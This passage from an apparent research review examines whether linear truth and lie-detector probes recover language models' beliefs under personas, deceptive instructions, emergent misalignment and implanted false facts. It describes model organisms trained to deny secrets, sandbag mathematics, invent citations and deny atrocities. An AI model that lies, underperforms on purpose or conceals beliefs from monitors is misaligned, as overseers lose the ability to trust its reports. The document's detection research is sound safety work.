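The last row uses different statements from the other rows. An emergently misaligned model has no historical period, so the lift is for claims that deny atrocities or praise the people responsible, while the behavioral rates cover thirteen categories of claim. The figure for character training is the rise in the persona's false beliefs compared with matched falsehoods at layer 30, which is not quite a lift. At layer 56, where the researchers measured emergent misalignment, that rise was +0.201, so character training and emergent misalignment are closer together than they appear in the table.

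The model fine-tuned to play Darwin illustrates how weakly a model can hold a character's views. It asserts that the aether carries light, but when challenged it gives up the claim while staying in character, saying that he is no physicist and should not have spoken with such certainty. The training prompt describes Darwin as modest and inclined to hedge, which may partly explain this. Modesty can't be the whole explanation, though, because the fine-tuned models defended 65% of the true statements their personas would accept and only 14% of the false ones.

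The fine-tuned models were also more likely to defend the persona's false beliefs that had higher probe scores. They defended about 7% of those that scored one standard deviation below the mean and 27% of those one standard deviation above it. Plausibility could explain some of this, since a plausible falsehood may both score higher and be easier to defend. A weaker relationship remained when Sturgeon and colleagues used the change in each score from training instead of the score itself.

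### A large gap with a small shift

Sturgeon and colleagues call prompting and persona fine-tuning shallow. At first sight, another of their results contradicts this. They measured how much each kind of false statement changed from its score without a persona:

gap = change for falsehoods the persona accepts − change for falsehoods the persona rejects

At layer 56, the gap was +0.93 for persona fine-tuning, +0.86 for the system prompt, +0.56 for character training and +0.46 for 32 biographical facts. The gap was positive for all fifteen personas under both persona fine-tuning and the system prompt.

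These figures are in the probe's raw units, not on the scale from 0 to 1. A gap can be positive even if no score rises. The layer 30 results, broken down by kind of statement, show what happened to the scores.

| Kind of statement | Change with system prompt | Change with persona fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Simple truths from any period | −2.38 | −2.55 |
| Obvious falsehoods | −1.99 | −2.11 |
| True, and the persona accepts it | −1.61 | −1.00 |
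| False, and the persona accepts it | −0.91 | −0.07 |
| False, and the persona rejects it | −1.88 | −1.67 |

Every score fell, even for simple truths, so much of the change must come from the altered context rather than a new view of the facts. With fine-tuning, the gap at this layer is −0.07 − (−1.67) = 1.60. Almost all of it comes from lower scores for the matched falsehoods, which Darwin would reject. The aether's score stayed about the same, so fine-tuning did not make it look true.

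On the rescaled measure, the persona's false beliefs rose from about 0.38 to 0.43 after fine-tuning, compared with 0.86 for true statements that the persona accepts. Results from a smaller model, Qwen 3 8B, are easier to interpret because the plain-text probe worked almost perfectly on its chat-formatted text. In that model, the gap between the two kinds of falsehood was +0.033 with the system prompt and +0.089 with persona fine-tuning, or 3% and 9% of the distance from false to true.

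Sturgeon and colleagues also tested modern truths that the persona would reject. If Darwin's worldview had replaced the model's, the score for "the continents drift" should have fallen more than the scores for truths Darwin knew. They found no significant difference of this kind with prompting, biographical facts or persona fine-tuning, although they hadn't matched the topics of the two groups. Character training did lower the scores for such modern truths on the larger model, and the trained model denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original did.

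"Shallow" therefore seems a fair description of how far the scores moved, but role-play may still have changed how the model represents truth. In the table, fine-tuning brought the scores for the persona's true and false beliefs closer together, because scores for the true ones fell by 1.00 and those for the false ones by only 0.07. We would expect this if the model had begun to treat them somewhat more alike. The evidence from layer 30 is weak either way, because the plain-text probe did no better than chance on chat-formatted text there.

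It is also uncertain how much of the gap depends on the particular character. In Llama, 32 biographical facts about the right person produced a gap of +0.88 at layer 30. A random mix of facts about the other personas produced +0.67, and neutral facts from an encyclopedia produced about +0.35. Perhaps any biographical details about people from the past make old theories seem to fit the context better. In Qwen, only the matching biography produced a positive gap.

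Such a gap could also arise if the truth probe partly measured what the persona would say. Sturgeon and colleagues tested this by training a second probe to separate the falsehoods a persona accepts from those it rejects. This probe was 95% accurate, and its direction was almost perpendicular to the truth direction (cosine −0.003). This suggests that the model represents what people of a period believed separately from what is true. But a low ordinary cosine can't establish that by itself, as the work on Mahalanobis cosines showed, and the second probe could have learned to recognise the style of superseded theories.

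### Whose turn the statement is in

Sturgeon and colleagues measured these scores by putting each statement in the user's turn of the conversation and reading the activations at its last word. The model playing Darwin was therefore reading the claim that the aether carries light, not asserting it. A model could keep track of what is true while reading a statement and still represent the statement differently when asserting it in character.

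They report that the results didn't change significantly when they put the statements in the model's own turn. That helps, but the researchers still supplied those statements, and probing answers that a model writes itself in character is a different test. The experiment also can't show how a probe behaves when the model's output differs from its belief, because the model hadn't said anything about the statement when the researchers read its activations.

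### Changing the assistant itself

Emergent misalignment produced larger shifts, which challenge persistence in a different way. In Llama, the lift was +0.29 for denials of historical atrocities and +0.27 for praise of their perpetrators, but only +0.01 for ordinary facts. Two Qwen models showed a similar pattern. The training also rotated the truth direction. The cosine between probes trained before and after it was 0.58 at layer 56, compared with about 0.97 at layer 30 for persona fine-tuning. Because a retrained probe might have followed a new feature, Sturgeon and colleagues also applied the original, frozen probe, which gave a larger lift of +0.48 for atrocity denial.

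More training doesn't seem to explain why the misaligned model differs from role-play. The researchers fine-tuned one persona, the mathematician Ada Lovelace, on 7,049 examples written in her character, using the same number of examples and the same training settings as for the bad medical advice. Her false beliefs rose by 0.17 in Llama, compared with 0.44 for the misaligned model's claims about atrocities. When challenged, the Lovelace model defended 3% of its claims and the misaligned model defended 46%.

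Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that persona fine-tuning points the model to a character it already contains, while emergent misalignment gives it a different worldview. In a related explanation, the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues, training that causes emergent misalignment changes who the Assistant is. A model playing Darwin still has an ordinary assistant to return to. If training on bad medical advice has altered that assistant, a probe may have no other belief to recover, and one that tracks the new belief could be working properly.

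It is less clear than the lifts suggest that the assistant's default belief changed. The misaligned Llama model gave misaligned answers to only 6% of open-ended questions. The behavioral tests started from a false claim that the researchers had already inserted as the model's own statement, so they don't show whether it would deny the Holocaust when asked directly. The misaligned models also defended false claims at high rates in every category, including ordinary facts, where the probe scores had barely moved. Part of their behavior may therefore be a general reluctance to retract false claims. The Llama model was less reluctant to retract true statements, defending 35% of them compared with 56% of its false claims.

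### Telling a model to lie

A model can play Darwin without identifying what he got wrong, but to lie on instruction it has to identify the false answer. Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, gave models simple statements to judge as "True" or "False". One prompt told the model to be honest, one gave no instruction about honesty, and one told it to be deceptive and judge incorrectly. On plain affirmative statements, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 97% under the honest prompt to 10% under the deceptive one.

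Long and colleagues then trained linear probes on the activations just before the answer. For all three prompts, the probes could read the answer the prompt called for, most clearly around layer 14 in Llama. They infer that the model's factual signal survives the instruction to lie and that later layers only choose the opposite word.

The probes only weakly support that inference. For the statement "Tokyo is in Japan", the probe's label is "True" under the honest prompt and "False" under the deceptive one. A probe trained only on deceptive prompts can get the same score by learning to predict the false answer or by learning the truth and reversing the sign. As the researchers put it, a single direction that predicted the required answer under every prompt would follow the answer rather than the fact. To tell whether a probe follows the answer or the fact, one has to train it on honest prompts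 and apply it unchanged to deceptive ones.

Their other evidence comes from sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite a list of activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Between layers 10 and 16 of Llama, the average features under the deceptive prompt moved sharply away from those under the honest prompt. The averages for the honest and neutral prompts stayed close throughout, with cosines above 0.95. The model does process the statements differently when told to deceive, but each average includes both true and false statements, so it could change simply because the model represents the instruction to deceive. The change doesn't show that the representations of true and false have swapped. Long and colleagues also say they did not test whether altering any of these activations changes the answer.

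Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023), in *Localizing Lying in Llama*, had already made the missing comparison in a larger model, LLaMA-2-70b-chat. They trained probes on individual attention heads to predict whether a statement was true, under one prompt that asked for honesty and another that told the model always to answer wrongly. When they tested the honest-prompt probes under the lying prompt, a fair number in the early-middle layers still worked, some with 90% accuracy. After about layer 23, many did far worse than chance, with accuracy as low as 10%. Over the same layers, the directions of the honest-prompt and lying-prompt probes went from similar to nearly opposite.

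Campbell and colleagues backed this up by changing the activations. When they copied the output of the attention heads in layers 19 to 23 from an honest run into a lying one, the share of correct answers rose from 2% to 63%. Copying the output of only 46 of those heads raised it to 83% on a set of scientific facts, so these heads evidently matter for producing the lie. They suggest that the model first estimates whether the statement is true and then reverses the result around these layers.

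### Facts first, persona later

The same idea could apply to role-play. On this two-stage account, a model computes what is true in its earlier layers and adapts it to the current persona in later ones. This would be efficient, because even very strange characters agree with everyone else about most things. A probe in the right middle layer could then detect the model's own belief before the persona had any effect.

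The account also fits the quirky models, where probes in the middle layers tracked the truth and those in later layers sometimes matched Bob's answers. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) found something similar without any character or instruction. They gave models up to 40 worked examples of a classification task with consistently wrong labels, such as "business" for every sports story. To see how the answer developed, they applied the model's final output step to each intermediate layer, which gives the answer the model would produce if it stopped there.

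Accuracy in the early layers was similar whether the examples were correct or incorrect, then diverged sharply. In GPT-J, an open model from 2021, the divergence began between layers 13 and 14 on nearly all the datasets. The table gives the average accuracy of three models on fourteen datasets, with and without their later layers.

| Model | Correct examples, whole model | Wrong examples, whole model | Wrong examples, later layers removed |
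|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 54.2% | 42.0% | 44.6% |
| GPT-J | 65.5% | 37.4% | 47.7% |
| GPT-NeoX | 61.7% | 45.2% | 46.1% |

Removing only the attention heads from GPT-J's later layers helped about as much as removing the whole layers, while removing only the other components did almost nothing. Halawi and colleagues traced part of the effect to heads that attend to similar earlier examples and copy their wrong labels. Removing five of these heads reduced the accuracy gap between prompts with correct examples and prompts with incorrect ones by 39% on average.

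This shows false context taking effect late in the network, but stopping early recovered only about 10 of the 28 points that GPT-J had lost, and less than 1 of the roughly 16 that GPT-NeoX had lost. If the right answer were complete in the middle layers and later layers only overrode it, stopping early should have recovered more. The task also differs from false belief, because labelling every sports story "business" may give the label a new meaning within the prompt.

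Lampinen and colleagues provide the clearest evidence against the two-stage account. They checked every layer in the conversations where Gemma's readings reversed on consciousness or chakras. Facts became reliably readable about a third of the way through the network, and the reversal was already present at that point and stayed fairly constant through the later layers. The probe never gave the factual answer to these questions at an earlier layer and then the character's answer at a later one.

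The architecture doesn't require such a stage. Each layer can draw on what the same layer has received about all the earlier text, so information about a persona can come in from the start, and a long conversation provides a lot of it. The difference from Campbell and colleagues' result could also come from the task. A model has to work out the right answer before it can give the opposite, so that kind of lie almost forces two stages. A model speaking as Aristotle can recall his astronomy directly, without using modern astronomy.

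The layer results for the historical personas are hard to interpret. In Llama, biographical facts produced a gap of +0.29 at layer 18, which was positive for 10 of the 15 personas. The gap grew to +0.73 by layer 22, where it was positive for all of them, and to +1.11 by layer 32. After persona fine-tuning, the gap was near zero or negative in the early layers and appeared only later. This may reflect late adaptation to the persona, or it may reflect the probes, which were poorly calibrated in the early layers. A probe that can't tell true from false will show no gap, whatever the model represents. Between layers 24 and 30, where a two-stage process might be under way, the plain-text probe failed on ordinary facts in chat format, even with no persona involved.

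## What probes track instead of belief

A probe that fails during role-play may never have detected truth. Even on plain statements, a high score shows only that the probe detects something that correlates with truth in the data used to train and test it. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) checked this in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* by adding "not" to the test sentences.

### Sentences with "not"

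They rebuilt an early truth probe by Azaria and Mitchell, a small four-layer neural network rather than a weighted sum. They trained it on LLaMA 30B's activations for statements about subjects such as animals, cities and inventions, then tested it on scientific facts. It classified 81–83% of them correctly, depending on the layer. On negated versions of the facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", its accuracy was 37–41%, worse than guessing.

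Levinstein and Herrmann then added the original scientific facts and 550 labelled negations of statements about companies to the training data, but the probe's accuracy on the negated scientific facts was still only 53–60%. They think the probe had probably learned some feature that correlates with truth in the training sets but not in slightly different sentences.

CCS, trained on pairs made of a simple sentence and its negation, did no better. Its loss came close to zero, but its accuracy was 50–57%, and CCS can't score below 50%. At the last layer, sentences without "not" had an average score of 0.968 and those with it had 0.035. The probe had learned to detect whether a sentence contains a negation, which reverses within each pair just as truth does. Burns and colleagues had tried to prevent this by subtracting each group's average activation. After that subtraction, no weighted sum of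 the activations can fully separate the two groups, because both have the same average score. But the probe behind these figures had a hidden layer, so it could use differences that the subtraction doesn't remove.

The probes' failure on negated sentences now looks less general than it did in 2023. Levinstein and Herrmann probed only layers 52, 56 and 60 of a 60-layer model, and their probes were flexible enough to fit incidental patterns. Poulis and colleagues found that linear probes on the middle layers of a newer model, trained on sentences without "not", worked well on sentences with it. But the rest of Levinstein and Herrmann's case doesn't depend on negation.

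### Properties that coincide with truth

To train a probe with labels, researchers need statements they can confidently label. This excludes "France is hexagonal" and any claim about what a higher minimum wage would do to employment. Among the remaining statements, truth coincides with many other properties, such as being true and easy to check online, being true and socially acceptable to say, or being believed by most Westerners. A probe for any of these would have done well on Azaria and Mitchell's data. Better datasets can rule out some of the alternatives, but Levinstein and Herrmann doubt that researchers could rule out all of them and still label the sentences. Azaria and Mitchell's data also include the claim that humans have five senses, which is widely believed but not clearly true. On mislabelled sentences like this, a probe for common belief would do better than a probe for truth.

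They argue that searching for coherence doesn't help. For any statement *x* and any property *P*,

Pr(*x* and *P*) + Pr(not *x*, or not *P*) = 1

so "true and commonly believed" obeys the laws of probability as well as "true" does. This doesn't quite show that CCS would accept such a feature, because CCS applies the same probe to both sentences in a pair. Take the claim that people use more than a tenth of their brains. It is true but not commonly believed, so it scores 0. Its negation is false, so it also scores 0, and the two scores should have added up to 1. The argument works better for "most people believe it", which gives opposite scores wherever most people have a view.

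Levinstein and Herrmann also argue that a probe can get every statement right without tracking the model's beliefs. Suppose your uncle is always wrong about the stock market. You could make excellent forecasts by reversing his, but your forecasts wouldn't be his beliefs, and he would go on investing according to his own. Training rewards a probe for accuracy, so the probe may likewise turn what is in the activations into correct answers that the model never uses. They therefore adopt three conditions from Jacqueline Harding: a pattern of activations must carry information about truth, the model must use it, and it must be possible for the pattern to be wrong. Researchers can't check the last condition with statements that the model always gets right.

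They do not conclude from this that models lack beliefs, and they regard the question as largely empirical. An investor who cares only about profit still needs beliefs about companies, and a model trained only to predict words might likewise need beliefs about the world.

### Fifteen characters who deny the facts

Von Klinski and colleagues tested whether existing lie detectors track coinciding properties instead of belief. Their dataset consists of 8,916 answers that models wrote themselves, whereas Sturgeon and colleagues mostly probed statements written for the model. Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B each answered 1,486 questions twice, once as an ordinary assistant and once as a character who denies the facts.

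The fifteen characters include a flat-earther, an astrologer, a Party member from Orwell's *1984*, a medieval physician and a follower of Ptolemy. Most of the system prompts are as short as "You are a dogmatic Ptolemaic astronomer", and none of them gives the answer to any question. The researchers kept a question only if all three models answered it correctly as the assistant and clearly contradicted that answer in character. One such question is whether the Earth travels around the Sun once each year.

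In the ordinary test, each answer follows the prompt that produced it. Every true answer comes after "You are a helpful assistant" and every false one after a character's prompt, so a probe could get a perfect score by detecting only the prompt. In the shared-persona test, both answers follow the character's prompt. For example, the assistant's sentence that the Moon landing was real appears as if the conspiracy theorist had said it.

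Von Klinski and colleagues evaluated eight earlier probes, one of them in two versions. All are linear and differ mainly in their training data. Five illustrate the range:

- Marks/Bürger Truth learned from true and false statements about cities and Spanish words, with and without "not", as plain text.
- Marks/Bürger Lie learned from the same statements in chat format. The user asks the model to state a fact, and the statement appears as its reply.
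- Goldowsky-Dill RepE learned from true scientific facts that follow an instruction to be either honest or dishonest. Only the instruction determines the label.
- The follow-up-question probe of Cooney and colleagues learned from a model that had answered questions about cities honestly or deceptively, as instructed. The user then asks "Did you lie?", and the probe uses the activations at the model's yes or no.
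- Cundy DolusChat learned from 129,776 truthful and dishonest replies, paired so that both follow the same prompt.

The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B, including a new probe described below.

| Test | Marks/Bürger Truth | Marks/Bürger Lie | Goldowsky-Dill RepE | Follow-up question | Cundy DolusChat | New probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.628 | 0.899 | 0.862 | 0.901 | 0.906 | 0.980 |
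| Shared persona | 0.607 | 0.885 | 0.438 | 0.328 | 0.901 | 0.976 |
| Likelihood | 0.982 | 1.000 | 0.399 | 1.000 | 0.639 | 1.000 |
| Persona belief | 0.621 | 0.791 | 0.747 | 0.993 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Compliance | 0.070 | 0.105 | 0.170 | 0.141 | 0.032 | 1.000 |

Goldowsky-Dill RepE dropped from 0.862 to 0.438 under the shared persona, as expected if the probe had learned to recognise instructions. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports a control experiment that supports the same explanation. Probes trained on honest and deceptive instructions could still tell the two apart when the model's reply contained no claim that could be a lie. The two probes in the table that did well on both the ordinary test and the shared-persona test, Marks/Bürger Lie and Cundy DolusChat, learned from data in which the prompt doesn't reveal the label.

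The follow-up-question probe fell furthest, from 0.901 to 0.328. When von Klinski and colleagues instead put both answers after the assistant's prompt, so that the character's answers were out of place, this probe scored 0.991, so inserting text that the model wouldn't have written can't fully explain the drop. The probe's output evidently depends on who is supposed to be speaking. Perhaps the question "Did you lie?" applies to the character, and a conspiracy theorist who has just called the Moon landing real has lied, because he believes it was faked. If so, the probe detects the character's lies quite well and fails only because von Klinski and colleagues define lying by what the assistant believes.

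### Likelihood, persona belief and compliance

In the shared-persona test, the true answer is usually the less likely one. It also contradicts the character's beliefs and goes against the instruction to play him. Von Klinski and colleagues set truth against each of these features separately, with the results shown in the last three rows of the table. They used the quiz that rewards wrong answers to test likelihood, Nora's false arithmetic to test persona belief, and the square brackets to test compliance, all described earlier. In each test, the probe should still score the true answer higher.

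Compliance misled the probes most. All the earlier probes scored below 0.5 on the compliance test, except one that ranked answers the wrong way round on several other tests. One possible cause can be seen in the training data for Marks/Bürger Lie, where the user asks the model to state a fact, so the model disobeys the user whenever it makes a false statement.

Nora's belief did little to lower the probes' scores on Llama, where none of the five fell below chance. Results on the other models were erratic. The Marks/Bürger Lie probe scored 0.791 on Llama, 0.000 on Gemma 3 and 1.000 on Gemma 4, although it was trained on the same statements each time. The persona-belief test has only 100 pairs, and if they are all much like Nora's, a probe that gets one wrong will probably get most of them wrong. Even so, these scores suggest that one can't infer what a probe has learned on one model from how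 it behaves on another.

Von Klinski and colleagues think the three features explain at least part of the failure under the shared persona. The evidence that compliance contributes is mixed. Cundy DolusChat had the lowest compliance score in the table and Marks/Bürger Lie had one of the lowest, yet these two held up best among the earlier probes when both answers followed the character's prompt. Breaking a rule about brackets and stepping out of character may produce quite different activations.

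### Training on forced wrong answers

The new probe is trained on the same kind of data as Marks/Bürger Lie, plus questions where obeying the prompt means answering wrongly. For example, the system prompt tells the model to answer "No" whatever the question, and the user asks "Does Oxygen have the symbol O?" The training data include both replies, with "Yes" labelled honest and "No" labelled deceptive. Between the two, the model gives "No" more than 99% of the probability.

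As a simplified example of why this helps, suppose that a probe's score is *αt* + *βc*, where *t* is +1 for a true reply and −1 for a false one, and *c* is +1 for an obedient reply and −1 for a disobedient one. In the ordinary statements, truth and obedience go together, so *c* = *t* and the score is (*α* + *β*)*t*. A probe that ignores truth (*α* = 0, *β* = 1) therefore classifies every statement correctly. In the forced questions, *c* = −*t* and the score is (*α* − *β*)*t*, so the same probe gets every answer wrong. A probe can classify both kinds of data correctly only if *α* > |*β*|. The same reasoning applies to likelihood, which the forced questions also set against truth.

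The resulting probe scored 0.976 under the shared persona. It scored perfectly on the three separate tests, but the researchers say this is less surprising because they designed the training data to remove those features. They also changed the earlier probes one step at a time to find out what made the difference.

| Version | Shared persona | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Marks/Bürger Truth | 0.607 | 0.070 |
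| The same, using the token that ends the turn | 0.898 | 0.164 |
| With chat format (Marks/Bürger Lie) | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| With forced wrong answers | 0.975 | 1.000 |

Most of the improvement under the shared persona came from using the activations at the end of the turn instead of at the end of the statement. The forced questions then removed about four fifths of the remaining shortfall, and they were the only change that fixed compliance. (The last row leaves out a third topic, chemical symbols, which the final probe also used and which made almost no difference.)

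Truth was therefore linearly readable in the same test where several earlier probes had failed, and at layer 20 of 80 in Llama, the same layer that Marks/Bürger Lie used. Those probes failed because of what they had learned, and their failures don't show that the character had displaced the truth. *The Truth Was Never Gone* similarly concludes that a score below chance under deceptive instructions doesn't by itself show that a model has lost the truth. It recommends training on both obedient and deceptive contexts when labelled examples are available. The result also supports the idea that all characters share one store of information, since this probe recovered the assistant's answer after training only on orders to answer wrongly, with no roles.

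### What 0.976 leaves open

The researchers discarded every question that the assistant got wrong, so a probe that tracked the facts or expert opinion would have scored as well as one that tracked the model's belief. To tell these probes apart, an experimenter needs models that hold a false belief or hide a true one. Cooney and colleagues trained such models and checked them by reading the models' reasoning.

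The follow-up-question probe's results are a reason for caution about the three separate tests. On Gemma 4 it scored 1.000 on likelihood, 1.000 on persona belief and 0.990 on compliance, but only 0.171 under the shared persona. None of the three features easily explains the low score, and von Klinski and colleagues infer that others remain to be found. A defender of the persona view could argue more simply that a sentence about Nora's odd arithmetic may not get the model to adopt her view, while "You are a staunch flat-earther" does. The probe would then be tracking a belief that the model was actually simulating.

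A probe could also separate the answers by tone, because the assistant wrote all the true ones and the characters wrote all the false ones. In one pair, the assistant cites "overwhelming evidence and expert consensus" for the Moon landing, and the conspiracy theorist replies that it's obvious the government faked it. The new probe probably doesn't depend on tone, since its training statements have almost none and it also works on bare numbers. But a classifier that sees only the words, like the baseline Garg proposes, would show how easy the shared-persona test is without access to the model.

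The new probe did worst on fictional characters. Under the shared persona, it scored 0.892 for the Harry Potter wizard on Llama and 0.693 on Gemma 3. Its average over all characters on Gemma 3 was 0.900. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that models are trained on so much text about these fictional worlds that facts about them get mixed up with facts about the real world. The questions may also be about the wizard's own world rather than the real one, and Ying and colleagues found that truth probes transfer well to fiction.

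Finally, every character here comes from a system prompt and answers a single question. This probe hasn't been tested on long conversations, which produced the largest reversals in Lampinen and colleagues' experiments.

### Coordinates made from personas

Von Klinski and colleagues improved a probe by choosing better training data. Another approach is to restrict which features a probe can use. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) start from the idea that a model produces text by simulating a character, so deceptive behavior in different situations may come from the same sort of character.

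The researchers had Llama 3.2 3B play eight deceptive roles, such as a spin doctor and a gatekeeper, and seven honest ones, such as an archivist and a whistleblower. Each role answered ten questions about situations where leaving something out would be convenient, such as what to tell a colleague taking over a troubled project. The researchers averaged the activations over each role's answers to get one vector per role, then ran PCA on these vectors. The first component separated the deceptive roles from the honest ones, and the ordinary assistant fell close to the honest group.

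To build a detector, they scored each new response along the first three components and trained a probe on those three numbers alone. With so few inputs, the probe is less able to fit the quirks of a particular dataset. They did the same with roles that flatter the user and roles that don't. Across five deception datasets and five sycophancy datasets, these three-number probes mostly did better than probes on the full activations when trained on one dataset and tested on another, especially where the full-activation probes had transferred badly. When the training and test data came from the same dataset, some did worse. Results for Llama 3 8B were broadly similar.

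The improvement didn't carry over to a larger model. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the deceptive and honest roles for Llama 3.3 70B. When they trained a probe on one dataset and tested it on others, its average AUROC was 0.639 in persona coordinates and 0.732 with the full activations. After they added ten roles about knowing and not knowing things, the probe in persona coordinates reached 0.866. A single direction, from the average honest role to the average deceptive one, reached 0.916. The same kind of direction beat the full-activation probe on Mistral and Gemma models but not on Qwen2.5 72B, where it scored 0.453 and the full-activation probe scored 0.559.

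A direction of this kind tracks what sort of character is speaking, which may have little to do with belief. The Ptolemaic astronomer is sincere, so there is no obvious reason a detector of spin doctors would flag him. Al Zami and colleagues also found that such directions can follow the wording of a reply. One of their datasets contains lies in which a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question. A direction built from their new roles flagged 88% of these lies. It also flagged 95% of the honest denials, but none of the honest answers that claimed knowledge, so it was essentially detecting "I don't know".

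To control for wording, they kept only the replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer," of which 78 were lies and 112 were honest denials. Their three main persona directions scored between 0.71 and 0.72 on these replies, lower than the best 2.5% of randomly chosen directions, which scored 0.733 or more.

Al Zami and colleagues then built a direction from knowledge instead of character. They took 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as unrecorded details about real places, and followed every question with the same denial. The direction was the difference between the average activations for the two sets, and it scored 0.793 on the identical replies. It also beat the random directions clearly on Mistral and narrowly on Qwen, but not on Gemma, where they had only 34 lies to test. This direction came closer than any of the persona directions to detecting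 what a model knows. But the lies and the honest denials answered different questions, so it could still be responding to differences between the questions.

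## Cases in which belief, persona and fact disagree

Suppose a model judges 960 of 1,000 statements correctly and consistently misjudges the other 40. If researchers looking for the model's beliefs grade probes against the facts, they will choose the wrong probe, because a perfect fact probe scores 100% and a perfect belief probe only 96%. If they discard the 40 mistakes, as von Klinski and colleagues did, both probes score 100%. Cooney and colleagues likewise tested prompted lies only on questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. Educated opinion also matches both fact and belief in these filtered sets, because researchers take their correct answers from sources that record it.

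The table shows four kinds of statement that would separate these candidates.

| Statement | Model's belief | Fact | Educated opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Cakes bake at 450°F", after training on documents that say so | True | False | False |
| "The user is female", after training to assume it | True | Unknown | None |
| "Python rounds 2.5 to 3", for a model that always answers 3 | True | False | False |
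| "48,271 × 90,637 = 4,375,138,627", for a model that can work it out | True | True | None |

Researchers can add a persona by having the model play someone who disagrees with it. It is harder to establish what the model itself believes without using the probe they want to test.

### Beliefs implanted by training

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used synthetic document fine-tuning to try to make Llama 3.3 70B believe 24 false claims, one at a time. For each claim, they had a language model write 40,000 documents, such as academic papers and news articles, based on a description of a world where the claim was true. They then trained Llama on these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. For comparison, they also used persuasive system prompts and a method that edits individual facts in Llama's weights.

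To find out how deeply the model held a claim, they first tested whether it used the claim in other tasks. A model that believed cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F should use the higher temperature when it writes code for a smart oven, and should adjust its safety advice for commercial kitchens. It should also raise its estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, since hotter ovens wear out sooner. They then challenged the claim by telling the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense, asking it to find the errors in a text that supported the claim, and having another model argue against the claim over four turns.

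Claims implanted by documents mostly passed both kinds of test, and the model often defended them with details from its training when challenged. These results depended on how plausible the claim was. Claims implanted by prompts also affected related tasks, but the model often gave them up when challenged. Editing the weights worked poorly throughout.

| Kind of claim | Example | Under challenge | Could a specially trained probe detect it? |
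|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Held | No |
| Event before the data ends | Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Held | In 2 of 5 cases |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane | Mostly held | Yes |
| Obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often gave way | Yes |

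The gravity claim shows why one test isn't enough. The model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The most plausible claims, which concern events after the model's data ended, have a different weakness. The model often favoured the false version even before it was trained on the documents, so the training had little to change.

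The last column of the table comes from a third kind of test, which uses the model's activations. Slocum and colleagues first applied an ordinary truth probe, trained on general knowledge. It classified most of the implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. It did the same for claims implanted by prompts, although the model often gave those up in debate. The probe might respond to whatever the context presents as true, or the prompt might produce a real belief that the model readily revises.

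The stricter probe in the table had to find a direction that marked implanted falsehoods as false, and marked as true both genuine facts and true claims implanted in the same way. Slocum and colleagues ran this test on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. They point out that finding such a direction doesn't prove that the model disbelieved the implanted falsehoods. The direction partly responded to how normal a text seemed, and the synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages did.

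Both of these tests are truth probes. If an experimenter counts a claim as believed only when a truth probe classifies it as true, a similar probe will pass the experiment almost automatically. To avoid this, the experimenter has to choose claims by the model's behaviour alone, using the related-task and challenge tests. Sturgeon and colleagues adapted such tests for their historical personas. But behavioural tests can't rule out that the model is playing someone who believes the claim and never drops the role.

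Implanted claims also don't separate the model's belief from its representation of common opinion. Thousands of documents that treat 450°F as normal for cakes teach the model both the claim and that bakers believe it. In one transcript, Qwen3-32B wrote while reasoning about cakes that 350°F was common advice, but still chose 450°F. Training on documents that describe 450°F as correct but widely doubted could separate belief from common opinion more consistently.

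Training that implants a claim may also disturb the features that a probe reads. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, found that training a model on documents to implant a single claim weakened its ability to tell real things from invented ones, such as the Tyrell Corporation of *Blade Runner*. They instead trained one model on documents about thousands of claims, each time putting the relevant claim in a marked part of the prompt. The model could then adopt a new claim placed there, and it kept most of its ability to distinguish the real from the invented.

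Sutradhar and Roger counted an answer as showing belief if it relied on a claim without citing the prompt as its source. On simple questions about new claims, the share of such answers rose from 9% in the original Qwen3-8B to 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after 10,000. These beliefs resisted challenges less well than those implanted one at a time. Sutradhar and Roger then rewarded the model for not citing the prompt. This raised its score on some tests but, as they warn, also made the score harder to trust, because a model can learn to stop mentioning its source without changing what it believes.

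One check that didn't depend on the models' answers was to decode their middle layers into words and count terms such as "false" and "wrong". These terms appeared often when the original model processed a false claim in the prompt, but rarely in the trained models. This is some evidence against silent disbelief. But the check also relies on reading the activations, so it can't serve as an independent standard for a truth probe.

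### Secrets checked in the model's reasoning

A model that believes cakes bake at 450°F will normally say so, so a probe that tracks its output is hard to tell from one that tracks its belief. Cooney and colleagues trained thirteen models that deny what they believe, starting from Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B, which write out their reasoning before they answer. Some assume that the user is female, or that the user is male, but deny knowing the user's gender. Others deliberately do badly at mathematics in English, or invent citations in answers about AI safety.

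To train each one, the researchers described the secret and the denial in a system prompt and recorded the model's reasoning and answers to about 2,000 questions. Another model made small corrections to these records. The researchers then trained the original model on the corrected records without the system prompt, so that the secret no longer depended on the prompt.

The researchers checked for belief by reading the models' reasoning and discarding any response in which the belief didn't clearly appear. Since the training records contained similar reasoning, a model could have learned to recite it. They therefore gave six of the thirteen models new tasks in which the secret mattered but nobody asked about it, such as the French translation described earlier. The models based on Qwen 3.6 assumed the gender they had been trained to assume in 78% of cases, and those based on Qwen 3.5 did so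 in 60%. On 94% of new problems, the mathematics models reasoned about underperforming. By comparison, an earlier model, which other researchers had trained to assume that its users were female, assumed a male user 23% of the time.

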